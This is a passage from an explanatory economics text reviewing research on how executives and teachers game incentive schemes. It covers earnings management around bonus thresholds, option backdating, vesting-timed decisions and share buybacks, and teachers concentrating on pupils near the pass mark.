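| 120 | +10 | 130 | 30 |
| 145 | +5 | 150 | 50 |
| 155 | −5 | 150 | 50 |
| 170 | −10 | 160 | 50 |

If earnings are 85, she can't reach the floor, because even the largest upward adjustment gives only 95. She lowers earnings by 10 instead, which doesn't affect this year's bonus and gives her 10 more to report next year. Accountants call this taking a bath. At 120 she adds the full 10. At 145 she adds only 5, because earnings above 150 bring no bonus. At 155 she moves the excess 5 into next year, and at 170 she moves 10 of the excess 20, the most the limit allows.

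She has much stronger reasons to do this when earnings are above the ceiling or below the floor than when they are between the two. If p is 2 per cent, moving $10m from a year above the ceiling to an ordinary year adds $200,000 to her bonuses, whereas moving it between two ordinary years only changes when the $200,000 arrives. Between the floor and the ceiling, she raises earnings only because she would rather have the money now and cannot be sure of next year's bonus.

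### Close to the floor

When earnings before discretionary accruals are between 90 and 110, the manager's best choice depends on next year. Suppose they are 95, she expects 125 next year, and she values a dollar of next year's bonus at 90 cents. If she raises this year's figure to 105, 5 counts toward this year's bonus, and she reports 115 next year, of which 15 counts. With next year's part discounted, the total is 5 + 13.5 = 18.5. If she lowers this year's figure to 85, nothing counts this year but 35 counts next year, worth 31.5. She therefore takes the bath, as she would whenever this year's earnings before discretionary accruals were below 108.

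Now suppose she expects a profit of only 80 next year. No adjustment can lift that above the floor, so she gains nothing by saving profit, and she raises this year's 95 to 105. She would do the same if she expected 170, because next year's bonus would still reach its maximum. Healy uses L′ for the profit level at which she switches from lowering reported profit to raising it. In this example, L′ can be anywhere from 90 to 108, depending on what she expects next year and how patient she is, so an outsider could not locate it from the contract and this year's accounts alone.

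According to an older theory, executives smooth earnings, adding profit in bad years and holding it back in good ones. Both this theory and the bonus theory predict lower reported earnings above the ceiling. Their predictions differ for a year like the 85 in the table, where an executive who wants smooth earnings would add 10 and one who wants the largest bonus would subtract 10.

### Healy's test

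Healy began with the 250 largest American industrial companies of 1980 and kept the 94 whose bonus terms he could use. His sample covered 1,527 company-years between 1930 and 1980. Thirty companies had plans with a ceiling as well as a floor. He could not tell which accruals were discretionary, so he used total accruals, the gap between reported earnings and cash flow from operations.

He then sorted the company-years into three groups. LOW held the years in which reported earnings were below the floor, UPP held the years in which cash flow was above the ceiling, and MID held the rest. Total accruals are usually negative, because depreciation reduces earnings without using cash. He therefore predicted that they would be lower in LOW and UPP than in MID.

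In plans with both a floor and a ceiling, the results matched the prediction at both limits and were unlikely to be due to chance. Results for plans with only a floor were mixed. Accruals averaged −3.7 per cent of assets in LOW and −1.6 per cent in MID, but the share of company-years with negative accruals was about the same (62 and 64 per cent). The clearest differences were in inventories and money owed by customers. Inventories added to accruals in 80 per cent of MID years, 69 per cent of UPP years and 59 per cent of LOW years.

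Healy admits that his way of sorting companies favours his theory. A company with a floor of 100 and cash flow of 108 might have to write off 12 because a warehouse burned down. It would report a profit of 96 and go into the LOW group with a negative accrual, although nobody chose to lower its profit. The UPP group has a similar weakness. When demand jumps, a company's cash flow rises while its inventories fall, which looks just like an executive holding profit back.

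To get around this, he compared companies with and without a ceiling. He divided the years above a ceiling into ten groups by cash flow and matched each group with years of similar cash flow at companies without one. Accruals were lower at the companies with a ceiling in nine of the ten pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, nine or more would come out this way about 1% of the time.

He repeated the comparison for years in which companies with a ceiling had not reached it. Profit that executives push out of a capped year has to appear in another year, so accruals in these years should be higher than at companies with no ceiling. They were, again in nine pairs out of ten. This makes the result much more convincing, because more cautious accountants at the companies with ceilings might explain lower accruals in capped years but could hardly explain higher accruals in the other years.

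Healy also looked at changes of accounting method, such as a switch to another way of depreciating machinery, which he could observe directly instead of inferring from totals. He collected 342 changes from 1968 to 1980, and those with a known effect on earnings did not follow the three zones. He argues that changing methods is a poor way to manage bonuses because it affects earnings for years and a company can hardly reverse it every time it moves into a different zone. Companies did change methods more often in the year after they adopted or altered a bonus plan, in nine of the twelve years he could compare. This evidence is weaker, and it does not show whether the changes raised or lowered earnings.

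### The argument about the floor

Later researchers mostly agreed with Healy about the ceiling and disagreed about the floor. *Additional evidence on bonus plans and income management* (Gaver, Gaver and Austin, 1995) found that companies below the floor had higher discretionary accruals than companies between the floor and the ceiling, which is the opposite of a bath and fits the smoothing theory.

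Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings*, had better information about pay than Healy because they used confidential data on individual executives' bonus plans. They confirmed that executives lowered earnings when their bonuses had reached the maximum. Below the floor, they found no significant difference from the middle zone, and they concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his result there. The burned warehouse shows how it could. Sorting the bad years by cash flow, as Healy did for the good ones, would not have solved the problem, because it can create the opposite error. If a researcher's estimate of earnings before accruals is too low, the estimate of accruals is too high by the same amount, and companies below the floor will seem to be raising their earnings.

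Company-wide figures also combine the decisions of many managers with different bonuses, which makes the effect of each bonus hard to isolate. In *Earnings-based bonus plans and earnings management by business-unit managers*, Guidry, Leone and Rock (1999) compared each unit's accruals with its own manager's bonus within a single large conglomerate. The other kinds of pay that senior executives receive were also less likely to distort their results. In 179 unit-years, they found lower accruals when earnings were below the bonus floor or above the ceiling, as Healy had predicted. In a published discussion of their work, Healy cautioned that senior executives influence a company's strategy in ways that unit managers do not. The result may therefore not apply to chief executives, but it is some of the best evidence that the bonus formula has the effect he described on managers who have little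 else to consider.

### Evidence from the tax account

Ma and Olson (2026), in the conference paper *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, point to a flaw that all these studies share. The studies compare one group's accruals with another's, so if executives in the middle zone raise earnings, the accruals of executives below the floor will look low even if those executives did nothing.

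Ma and Olson use the tax expense instead. American companies estimate during the year what their tax rate for the whole year will be, and the tax account is one of the last they close. Suppose a company has $200m of profit before tax and estimated its tax rate at 30 per cent in the third quarter. At that rate it would earn $140m after tax. If the bonus floor is $142m, a final rate of 29 per cent would be enough to reach it. Ma and Olson treat the $140m as earnings before any last-minute adjustment and the change in the tax rate as the adjustment. They can then see which way each company moved its earnings without comparing it with others.

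Ma and Olson collected data on 948 company-years from 2010 to 2017 in which the chief executive's bonus depended on after-tax earnings under standard accounting rules. Companies that finished below the floor tended to raise their tax expense in the fourth quarter, and by more the further below they were. A typical increase in the distance went with a rise of about 2.6 percentage points in the tax rate. For a company with $10bn of assets, that would take roughly $15m off the year's profit. Between the floor and the ceiling, companies tended to lower their tax expense. Above the ceiling Ma and Olson found no effect, although other studies had confirmed Healy's finding there. Their results below the floor agree with Healy's, which others had doubted.

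| Study | Sample | Below the floor | Above the ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healy | 1,527 company-years, 1930–1980 | Lower | Lower |
| Gaver and colleagues | 837 company-years, 1980–1990 | Higher | Not tested |
| Holthausen and colleagues | 443 company-years, 1982–1990 | No clear difference | Lower |
| Guidry and colleagues | 179 unit-years at one conglomerate | Lower | Lower |
| Ma and Olson | 948 company-years, 2010–2017 | Lower | No effect found |

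The first four rows compare accruals with those in the middle zone, and the last gives the direction of the tax adjustment.

The new evidence on the floor is better than the old but still inconclusive. Ma and Olson still assign companies to the bottom group by their final earnings, so they would count an unexpected tax bill that pushed a company below its floor as a deliberate bath. A company in real trouble may also have to write off tax benefits it no longer expects to use, which raises its tax expense regardless of its executives' bonuses. However, they found larger adjustments at companies that had misstated their taxes, which suggests some manipulation.

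The absence of a ceiling effect also has more than one possible explanation. Tax is only one account, so an executive above the ceiling may already have held back profit through inventories or late deliveries, which would not appear in the tax figures. Ma and Olson add that a needlessly high tax bill can bring criticism, and that directors can adjust a chief executive's pay afterwards, which makes it less certain that saving profit for next year will benefit the executive.

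### Where pay jumps

Under Healy's formula, the bonus rises gradually from zero at the floor and stops rising at the ceiling, without a jump at either. Many later plans pay a substantial sum as soon as the executive reaches the floor. *Compensation goals and firm performance* (Bennett, Bettis and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the scale that the bookseller Barnes & Noble used in 2012. Executives received 62.5 per cent of the target payout if profit was between 75 and 100 per cent of its target, the full payout once profit reached 100 per cent, and 108.5 per cent of the target payout once it reached 112.5 per cent. An executive could therefore gain 37.5 per cent of the target payout by raising profit from 99 to 100 per cent of its target, but nothing by raising it from 101 to 111 per cent.

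Plans in which pay jumps at the floor should produce much more upward adjustment than Healy's. Ma and Olson found details of the payout scale for 893 of their company-years, and pay jumped at the floor in 71 per cent of them. Across all the plans, reaching the floor brought an average of 28.7 per cent of the target bonus. Companies in the middle zone used their tax expense to raise earnings when the plan had such a jump, but Ma and Olson found no significant sign of this when the bonus started from zero. They had only 258 company-years of plans without a jump, so they could have missed a small effect. But the effect should be weak in those plans, because an executive in the middle of Healy's formula gains little from raising earnings except earlier payment.

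Ma and Olson also report that the adjustment was strongest at companies that would have missed the floor at their third-quarter tax rate. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company entered this group only if its tax change had carried it over the floor, so its tax rate had to fall, and by more when the gap was wider. They reran the main test for the middle zone without these companies, and the result held. Their figures also imply that 328 company-years would have ended below the floor at the third-quarter rate, and 327 did. Some companies may have moved above the floor while others fell below it, but the tax adjustments hardly changed the total number of chief executives who cleared it.

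Bennett and colleagues studied 5,810 grants of cash, shares or options to chief executives at 974 large American companies from 2006 to 2012. Each grant was tied to a published goal for earnings, sales or profit. To look for bunching at these goals, the researchers measured how far each result was from its goal. The number of results changed abruptly at both the floor (p = 0.018) and the target (p = 0.01), the level at which the plan pays the expected amount. Many companies hit the earnings target exactly or beat it by a cent a share, and very few fell a cent short, according to a summary from Washington University, where two of the researchers taught.

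The pile-up was clearest for earnings-per-share goals. For sales and profit goals, the main test found no significant jump in the number of results at the target. The earnings-per-share finding calls for some caution, because Bennett and colleagues did not know which of four versions of the measure each contract used and took the one closest to the target. This makes results on both sides look closer to the target than they may have been, but it does not obviously explain why so many more fell just above it than just below.

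Most of the plans had no jump in pay at the target, so something else must explain the bunching in those plans. A change in the pay rate at the target may be part of the explanation. Results bunched just above the target where the pay rate fell beyond it (p = 0.06), but did not bunch significantly where the rate rose (p = 0.11). This is roughly what standard theory predicts, and it contrasts with the clothing stores, where Kuhn and Yu found bunching at points where the rate rose. The two p-values are too close together to be strong evidence on their own, but a separate comparison by repeated sampling supported the same pattern.

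Bennett and colleagues also found reasons outside the pay formula to beat a target only narrowly. Boards set higher targets after good years, which discourages executives from beating a target by much, as with sales quotas. Companies that had only just beaten one year's target were about 9 per cent more likely to meet the next. Missing a target was also associated with a rise of 1.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of dismissal, which more than doubled the usual risk, though this estimate is rough because the sample contained only 31 dismissals. A chief executive may care more about keeping the job than about a slightly larger bonus.

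### Accounting, spending cuts and hard work

As in the clothing stores, bunching may come from extra effort, which Bennett and colleagues admit they cannot observe. They found no bunching when a goal depended on a company's rank among its competitors, and they take this as a sign that executives manage their reported figures to meet fixed goals. But this check does not separate accounting from effort, because nobody can use either one to aim just above a rival's result before the rival has reported it.

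Comparing companies that just beat a goal with those that just missed it is more informative. Those that just beat an earnings-per-share goal had higher abnormal accruals (accruals above what a statistical model predicts for such a company), and their research and development spending had grown less. Those that just beat a profit goal had held back sales and administrative spending. Bennett and colleagues warn that the two groups may differ in other ways because executives help choose their goals, so the comparison does not establish cause.

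If the pattern does reflect deliberate choices, the research cuts are more worrying than the accruals. An accrual mostly moves profit from one year to another, and shareholders lose the extra bonus and some accuracy in the accounts. Cancelling a research project may cost them far more, but the project could also have been a bad one, and the accounts would look the same either way. Healy's model leaves out such cuts because it assumes that executives adjust the figures after the year's business is done.

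Executives should find it harder to fine-tune results when their pay depends on several goals, because bringing earnings to just above one goal may overshoot another. Bennett and colleagues compared the number of results on either side of the target and found a clear excess just above it for single goals (p = 0.01) and none for multiple goals (p = 0.90). But in a regression that counted results close to a goal on either side, the clustering was stronger for multiple goals, so it is too early to say that adding goals to a contract prevents gaming.

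### Pressure from the stock market

Executives also care about reported earnings because investors react to them and analysts publish forecasts of them. Earlier studies reviewed by Bennett and colleagues found that companies managed earnings to avoid a small loss or to meet analysts' forecasts. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a survey of finance chiefs in which, as Bennett and colleagues note, a majority admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. An executive who wants smooth earnings has a reason to raise them in a bad year, which counteracts the incentive to take the bath that Healy's formula predicts.

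In Ma and Olson's data, the motive to earn a bonus overlaps closely with the motive to meet analysts' forecasts. In the middle zone, 52.4 per cent of companies would have met the forecast at their third-quarter tax rate, and 59.1 per cent did after the final adjustment. Companies lowered their tax expense significantly when they were short of the forecast, but not when they had already met it. Some of what looks like bonus-seeking in this zone is therefore probably an effort to satisfy investors. Below the floor, the share of companies that met the forecast fell from 14.1 to 12.2 per cent, which is hard to explain as an attempt to please analysts. These companies lowered their earnings more when they were also going to miss the forecast. Their executives may have reasoned that it was better to report all the bad news at once, which would make sense with or without a bonus.

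When the bonus target and the analysts' forecast conflict, executives seem to give the forecast a lot of weight. Armstrong and colleagues (2024), cited by Ma and Olson, found that chief executives were less likely to meet a bonus target for earnings per share when it was higher than the analysts' forecast. Executives may stop pushing once investors are content. But a target above the forecast may also simply be hard to meet, since analysts are often well informed.

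Healy's comparison of plans with and without a ceiling is the best evidence that the bonus itself matters. Companies with a ceiling reported less profit above it, and more below it, than similar companies without one. Market pressure cannot easily explain this, because investors have no reason to want lower earnings at exactly the point where an executive's bonus stops growing. Some of Bennett and colleagues' findings also support the view that the bonus matters. The excess of results just above the target was significant for cash awards but not for share awards, and it is hard to see why investors would care which of these an executive received.

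Share-based pay may also help explain why Ma and Olson found no ceiling effect between 2010 and 2017. In the decades after Healy's sample ended, companies tied chief executives' wealth much more closely to the share price. An executive who has earned the maximum bonus and owns a lot of shares has a reason to save profit for next year's bonus, but also a reason to report it now to raise the share price. Ma and Olson found weak evidence (p < 0.10) that companies above the ceiling lowered their tax expense more when the chief executive had more to gain from a higher share price. The same bonus ceiling could therefore have led to lower reported earnings in 1970 and to no change, or even higher earnings, in 2015.

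## Executives: share options, vesting dates and per-share targets

An executive can adjust annual earnings through an accounting estimate, but she cannot adjust the share price that way because investors set it. If her pay depends on the share price, the price matters to her mainly on particular days, such as when the company grants her an option or when she becomes free to sell. If she can influence which day counts, or what investors know on that day, she can raise her pay without making the company more valuable.

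### What a grant date is worth

A share option is a right to buy a share later at a fixed exercise price. Companies usually set that price at the market price on the day of the grant, so the holder profits only if the share price rises above it.

Suppose a board gives its chief executive 100,000 options when the share price is $40, but dates the grant three weeks earlier, when the price was $30. If she uses the options when the price is $55, she pays $3m instead of $4m for shares worth $5.5m. Her extra $1m of profit comes from the other shareholders, because their company receives $1m less for the new shares. The false date would gain her less than $1m if the price ended between $30 and $40, and nothing if it fell below $30 and stayed there.

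The board could have given her $30 options openly. *On the timing of CEO stock option awards* (Lie, 2004) lists reasons why boards avoided this. Accounting rules required the company to charge the discount against its earnings, and shareholders disliked discounted options. The board also could not always grant more options instead, because option plans limited the number.

### Foresight or hindsight

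Companies seem to have granted options at times that favoured the recipients. Yermack (1997), in *Good Timing*, studied 620 awards to chief executives of Fortune 500 companies between 1992 and 1994. Over the 50 trading days after an award, the company's shares beat the market by more than 2 per cent on average. The pattern of earnings announcements suggested that chief executives received options shortly before good news.

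Lie collected data on 5,977 share option awards made from 1992 to 2002. He classified 1,668 of them as unscheduled, mostly because they did not fall within a week of the anniversary of the previous year's award. Adjusted for market movements, share prices fell by about 3 per cent in the 30 trading days before the unscheduled awards. They then rose by 2 per cent in the ten days after the awards and by almost another 2 per cent in the following twenty. Around scheduled awards, the fall and the rise were each about 1 per cent. The pattern around unscheduled awards grew stronger over the decade.

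Executives could have produced this pattern by foresight only if they were extraordinarily good at predicting their company's share price. Lie proposed a simpler explanation, now known as backdating, in which some companies waited and then chose a past date when the price had been low.

Backdating takes no skill. Suppose a share starts at $40 and rises or falls by $1 each day with equal probability. A board that fixes the grant date in advance gets an exercise price of $40 on average. If it waits two days and picks the date with the lowest of the three closing prices, the average is $39.25. If it waits 20 days, the average is about $36.90. The recorded grant date will also tend to follow a fall and precede a rise, because the board has picked the lowest point.

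To test this explanation, Lie used movements of the whole market. An executive may know that her company is about to announce a large contract, but she is unlikely to know where the market will go next week. But someone choosing among past dates will often pick a day when the whole market was low. Lie compared each award date with five random dates for the same company, using only the part of the share's return that a standard model predicts from market-wide factors. Unscheduled awards were more likely after this part had been low and before it was high, and the effect was clearest in the two days before and after the award (p < 0.01). He found no such effect for awards made within a day of the anniversary of the previous year's award.

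Lie acknowledged that insiders might be able to predict the market, but he knew of no evidence that they could do so over days or weeks. His test works only on averages, so it could not identify the companies responsible.

Backdating explains Yermack's result less well than it explains Lie's. It should produce a fall in the share price before the grant as well as a rise after it, and Yermack found only the rise. Some of the chief executives in his earlier sample may really have received options just before good news, as he thought.

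### The two-day rule

Before 29 August 2002, American executives could often wait until 45 days after the end of the company's financial year to report a grant of share options. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, then began requiring them to report grants within two business days.

Heron and Lie (2006), in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?*, used this change to separate backdating from good timing. Under the new rule, a company could still grant options just before good news, but it had little time to look back for a date with a low price. The price pattern should therefore have continued if it came from good timing and mostly disappeared if it came from backdating.

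Most of the pattern disappeared after the change. Heron and Lie compared 1,647 unscheduled grants made between January 2000 and the change with 1,578 made by large companies between the change and November 2004. In the earlier period, relative to the model's predictions, shares fell by 5.6 per cent in the 30 trading days up to the grant and rose by 3.7 per cent in the 30 days after it. In the later period, the fall and the rise were each about 1 per cent. The gain on the day after the grant dropped from 1.26 to 0.27 per cent.

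This comparison alone does not settle the matter, because the rule also made well-timed grants visible within days, which may have discouraged them, and executives had other reasons to be careful after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Heron and Lie therefore looked at how long executives took to report their grants under the new rule, and found that about a fifth missed the deadline.

| Trading days from grant to report | Number of grants | Price change in the 30 days up to the grant | Price change in the 30 days after it |
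| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One or fewer | 670 | −0.35% | +0.27% |
| Two | 1,857 | −1.18% | +1.85% |
| Three | 546 | −1.81% | +2.57% |
| More than three | 663 | −3.14% | +7.31% |

The pattern is absent when executives reported grants at once and strongest when they reported late, as expected if companies were looking back for low prices. When executives reported on the third day, prices rose by 0.78 and 0.43 per cent on the first two days after the grant, and no single day after the report showed a clear gain. Someone choosing the grant date with hindsight could have seen the first two days' prices but not those after the report. Companies that reported late may also have been badly run and have timed grants to come before good news, but that would not explain when the gains stopped, because good news that an executive had foreseen would have no reason to arrive before she filed a form.

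The rule did not eliminate the advantage. *Stock Option Grants* reports that abnormal returns in the 30 days after executives' grants were 6 per cent before the 2002 reform, 2.4 per cent after it and 1.2 per cent after further disclosure rules in 2006. Some of the remaining advantage may have come from the good timing that Yermack described, which a reporting deadline does not prevent.

Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated that 29.2 per cent of firms manipulated at least one grant to a top executive between 1996 and 2005. Among unscheduled grants at the market price, they estimated that 23 per cent were manipulated before firms had to report grants within two days, and 10 per cent afterwards. Manipulation was more common at firms with volatile share prices, where choosing a past grant date can bring a larger gain.

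### An action nobody had listed

According to the SEC's 2003 complaint against Peregrine Systems, which Heron and Lie quote, the administrator of the company's option plan looked back over the period between quarterly board meetings and chose the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. The SEC said the company understated its expenses by about $90m as a result. At Mercury Interactive, investigators identified 49 cases of backdating between 1996 and 2002.

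Backdating is close to the line between gaming and fraud. The option plans that Lie read did not forbid a grant date earlier than the board's decision. But if the share price had risen since the recorded date, the options were already worth something when the board granted them, and accounting rules required the company to count that value as an expense. The SEC treated failing to do so as financial fraud.

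Anyone who read an option contract in 1992 could have predicted that executives would want a grant date with a low share price, but not that companies would falsify the date. Yermack and later researchers looked for executives who used their knowledge of coming news. Lie could still call backdating a new hypothesis in 2004, although he and Heron later estimated that companies had already been doing it for years.

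### Investment when shares vest

Executives usually have to wait before they can sell the shares or use the options they receive. When the wait ends, the shares or options vest. Most grants take three to five years to vest fully.

Vesting affects how much today's share price matters to an executive. Suppose she owns $6m of shares, and cancelling a research project would raise the share price by 1 per cent now but lower the shares' eventual value by 0.3 per cent. If she plans to sell $1m of shares this quarter and keep $5m, cancelling earns her $10,000 on the sale and costs her $15,000 on the rest, so she keeps the project. If $3m has just vested and she plans to sell it, cancelling earns her $30,000 and costs her $9,000. A self-interested executive should therefore be more willing to cut long-term spending when a lot of her equity vests.

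Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether chief executives cut investment when their equity is due to vest, using 26,724 quarterly records of American chief executives from 2006 to 2010. They compared investment with the amount of equity due to vest each quarter rather than with actual share sales, because a chief executive who privately expects trouble may sell shares and cut investment for the same reason. The amount due to vest depends largely on grants that boards made years before.

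Investment grew more slowly in quarters when more equity vested. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the growth of research and capital spending was lower by 0.2 per cent of assets a year, which was 11 per cent of the average rate of investment, or about $1.8m a year at the median company. The chief executive sold about $140,000 more in shares in the quarter. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance and to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

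The effect is modest, as one would expect from theory. Chief executives had an average of $785,000 vesting in a quarter and $5.7m still unvested, so a cut that did serious long-term damage would usually have cost them more than it earned them.

The link between vesting and spending cuts held when Edmans and colleagues counted only grants at least two years old. This makes it less likely that boards timed equity to vest when they expected investment opportunities to decline, because they would have had to forecast the right quarter years ahead. The link also held without grants that vest only if the company meets a profit goal, for which a spending cut could cause vesting rather than result from it.

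It is harder to tell whether the cuts hurt shareholders. If chief executives tend to spend too much, caring more about the current share price may stop them from wasting money. Edmans and colleagues found no sign that companies became more efficient in other ways in the same quarters, but a manager can cancel a wasteful project without improving anything else. Later share prices cannot easily settle the question. Edmans (2019) explains in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that many other decisions affect long-run returns and that the sample covered only a few years.

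A change in accounting rules provides separate evidence that vesting affects investment. It led some companies to let options vest earlier than planned, and Ladika and Sautner found in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* that investment then fell. The worry about boards' forecasts does not apply here, because the accounting change prompted the new dates. But early vesting also meant that chief executives gave up less money by leaving. Another study of the same episode, by Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, found that their voluntary departures rose from 6 to 19 per cent a year. Executives who were about to leave could therefore account for some of the fall in investment.

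### News in vesting months

Cutting a project takes effort and may do lasting harm. Moving an announcement by a few weeks is easier, so executives probably shift the timing of news more often than the timing of investment.

Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues (2018), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, examined 337,547 company news items. They separated announcements whose timing the chief executive could probably choose, such as those about products and clients, from those with little flexibility, such as quarterly earnings. They used vesting dates to predict when chief executives would sell shares. In the predicted months, companies released 0.57 more items with flexible timing, an increase of 20 per cent. The increase came from positive news, and announcements with little flexibility did not increase.

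Companies also released less news in the months just before and after a vesting month, which suggests that chief executives moved announcements rather than simply having more to announce. Oyer looked for the same pattern in sales around the end of the fiscal year. An extra announcement in a vesting month raised the share price by about 0.4 per cent over 16 days, but part of the gain had gone after 31 days. The median chief executive who released news around a vesting date sold shares five days later.

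An annual routine could produce some of these results. Options vest on the anniversary of the grant, so a company that launches a big product every March and also grants its options in March would release more news in vesting months without any gaming. Edmans and colleagues allowed for months with earnings announcements, annual meetings and board meetings, but some routines are harder to identify. Their stronger evidence against this explanation is that the increase in news disappeared in months when the only options vesting had an exercise price above the current share price, and executives therefore had no reason to exercise them. An annual routine would have produced the increase whether or not the options were worth exercising.

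The chief executive gained little. A price rise of 0.4 per cent on an average of $5.26m of equity vesting in a year is worth $21,040. Edmans and colleagues do not claim that this is a major cost to shareholders, though investors who sold before a delayed announcement lost money as a result.

When executives are about to receive options, they instead want a low share price. Daines, McQueen and Schonlau (2018, cited in Edmans and colleagues) found that companies tended to issue negative earnings guidance before scheduled option grants and positive guidance after them. Fixing a grant date in advance prevents backdating, but executives then know when bad news would benefit them.

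### Buying back shares to reach a target

Many executives' bonuses depend on earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. An executive can raise the ratio by increasing profit or by having the company buy back some of its shares.

Suppose a company earns $200m and has 100 million shares, so it earns $2.00 a share, and an executive gets a bonus if that figure reaches $2.02. At the start of the year the company spends $100m buying back 2.5 million shares at $40 each. If that cash would have earned 3 per cent after tax, profit falls to $197m. But only 97.5 million shares remain, so earnings per share rise to $2.02 and the executive gets the bonus.

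The buyback raises earnings per share because each $40 share carried $2 of profit, a yield of 5 per cent, while the cash used to buy it would have earned 3 per cent. At a share price of $80, the yield would be 2.5 per cent and the same $100m buyback would lower earnings per share to slightly under $2.00. A reader of the contract could therefore predict that an executive just short of the target would want a buyback, and that it would help at a company whose shares are cheap relative to its profit.

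Cheng, Harford and Zhang (2015), in *Bonus-Driven Repurchases*, collected the bonus terms of US chief executives by hand for 1992 to 2007. Companies were more likely to buy back shares when the bonus depended directly on earnings per share, especially when earnings per share were just below the bonus threshold. Buybacks increased the likelihood and size of the chief executive's bonus only when the bonus used this measure.

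The comparison around the bonus threshold is more convincing than one between companies with and without such bonuses, because boards may choose per-share targets at companies that already plan to buy back shares. Kim and Ng (2018), in *Executive Bonus Contract Characteristics and Share Repurchases*, made a similar comparison using what earnings per share would have been without a buyback. Managers bought back more shares when this figure just missed the threshold and fewer when it was above the level that earned the maximum bonus. Kim and Ng found no effect when the figure was further below the threshold, where a buyback was less likely to secure the bonus.

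Managers may also buy back shares they think are undervalued. If so, the shares should do unusually well later, but Cheng and colleagues found no such gains after bonus-driven buybacks.

The wish to meet analysts' forecasts is a more serious rival explanation, as it was for the tax adjustments. *The Real Effects of Share Repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2015) found that companies that would have just missed the forecast without a buyback were much more likely to make one that raised earnings per share than companies that would have just met it. Some buybacks that seem intended to secure a bonus were therefore probably made to meet a forecast. But forecasts cannot easily explain why managers bought back less once they had earned the maximum bonus, because that point, like Healy's ceiling, had no obvious importance to investors.

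A buyback is gaming only if the company had something at least as good to do with the money. Almeida and colleagues found that buybacks made to meet forecasts were associated with lower investment, fewer employees and less cash, which suggests that some companies gave up useful spending to pay for them. Buybacks made for a bonus may do similar harm, but a company with idle cash and no good projects loses little by returning the money to shareholders, even if the chief executive's motive is the bonus. A board can remove the incentive by calculating the bonus using the number of shares outstanding when it set the target.

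## Teachers: pass marks and test preparation

Executives can adjust many of the figures that decide their bonuses, but teachers depend on what their pupils write in an exam. To improve the results, teachers can choose which pupils to help and what to teach them, and in some schools they can also choose who sits the exam and how to mark it.

Much of the evidence comes from schemes that pressure schools but do not pay teachers for results. According to a VoxEU column, many American states adopted rewards and sanctions based on test scores in the late 1980s and 1990s, and the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 made this accountability national policy. Under most of these systems, a school with poor results might face bad publicity, probation or closure, while its teachers' salaries stayed the same. The Chicago studies discussed below concern such schemes. In New York, the main stakes were the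 pupils' diplomas, although schools also felt pressure and one experiment offered staff a bonus. Teachers in Kentucky, Kenya and India received money or prizes for results, as did those in three later trials in China, Tanzania and Uganda.

The distinction matters for prediction because a teacher under a cash formula can calculate what one more pass is worth, while a head teacher who fears probation has to guess.

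### Which pupils are worth an hour

Suppose that only the number of pupils who pass counts, and that the pass mark is 60. Each pupil's actual score varies around the teacher's guess, m, in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 marks. The pupil's chance of passing is then Φ((m − 60)/8), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Raising m by one mark adds about φ((m − 60)/8)/8 to that chance, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

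| Expected score | Chance of passing | Gain from one extra mark (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.6% | 0.2 |
| 50 | 10.6% | 2.3 |
| 58 | 40.1% | 4.8 |
| 70 | 89.4% | 2.3 |
| 80 | 99.4% | 0.2 |

If an hour of help adds one mark for any pupil, an hour spent on the pupil at 58 raises the pass rate about 22 times as much as an hour spent on the pupil at 40 or 80. Spending many hours on one weak pupil is also less effective than helping several pupils near the pass mark. Twenty hours would give the pupil at 40 an even chance of passing, which adds half a pass on average. Sharing those 20 hours among four pupils at 58 would add almost one.

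The advantage depends on how well the teacher can predict scores. If the standard deviation were 16 marks instead of 8, an extra mark would be worth 2.5 points for the pupil at 58 and 1.1 for the pupil at 40, a ratio of only about two. Teachers are therefore likely to concentrate more on borderline pupils as the exam approaches and practice papers show who they are. If the pass mark fell to 45, with the standard deviation back at 8, an extra mark would be worth more for the pupil at 40 (4.1 points) than for the pupil at 58 (1.3 points).

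Concentrating on borderline pupils is gaming only if the school authority also values the progress of other pupils. Most authorities claim that they do, and the No Child Left Behind Act was named after this aim. If passing is what matters, as it may for a trade licence, a teacher who concentrates on borderline pupils is doing what the authority wants.

### Chicago's weakest pupils

Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, looked for this pattern in Chicago, where schools faced sanctions but teachers had no bonus at stake. The Illinois state test began to count under No Child Left Behind in 2002. They compared fifth-graders who took it that year with fifth-graders who had done about as well in third grade but took the same exam a year earlier, when little depended on it. They also compared sixth-graders before and after Chicago's own accountability reform of 1996 in a similar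 way.

After both reforms, pupils in the middle of the range scored higher in reading and maths. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the proficiency standard determines how teachers divide their time among pupils of different ability.

They inferred the teachers' attention from the pupils' scores, so other explanations are possible. Weak pupils may be harder to help, and a test far above their level may not measure what they learn. But if teachers had worked harder with everyone, the weakest pupils would probably have gained something, and they showed no gain under either reform. Unlike the difficulty of teaching weak pupils, the pass-mark model also explains why the strongest pupils gained less reliably than those in the middle.

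A school can also raise its pass rate by excluding pupils who are likely to fail. If 50 of 100 pupils pass, the rate is 50 per cent. If the school excludes ten pupils who have no chance of passing, the rate rises to 56 per cent. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, studied Chicago's 1996 policy, which made low-scoring pupils repeat a year and put their schools and teachers on probation. According to Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010), he found that some schools raised their scores by putting more pupils into special education. Some of those pupils may already have needed it, and the new tests may only have drawn attention to them. Still, the policy gave schools a reason to move the same pupils whom a teacher in the pass-mark model would neglect.

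### Marking one's own pupils

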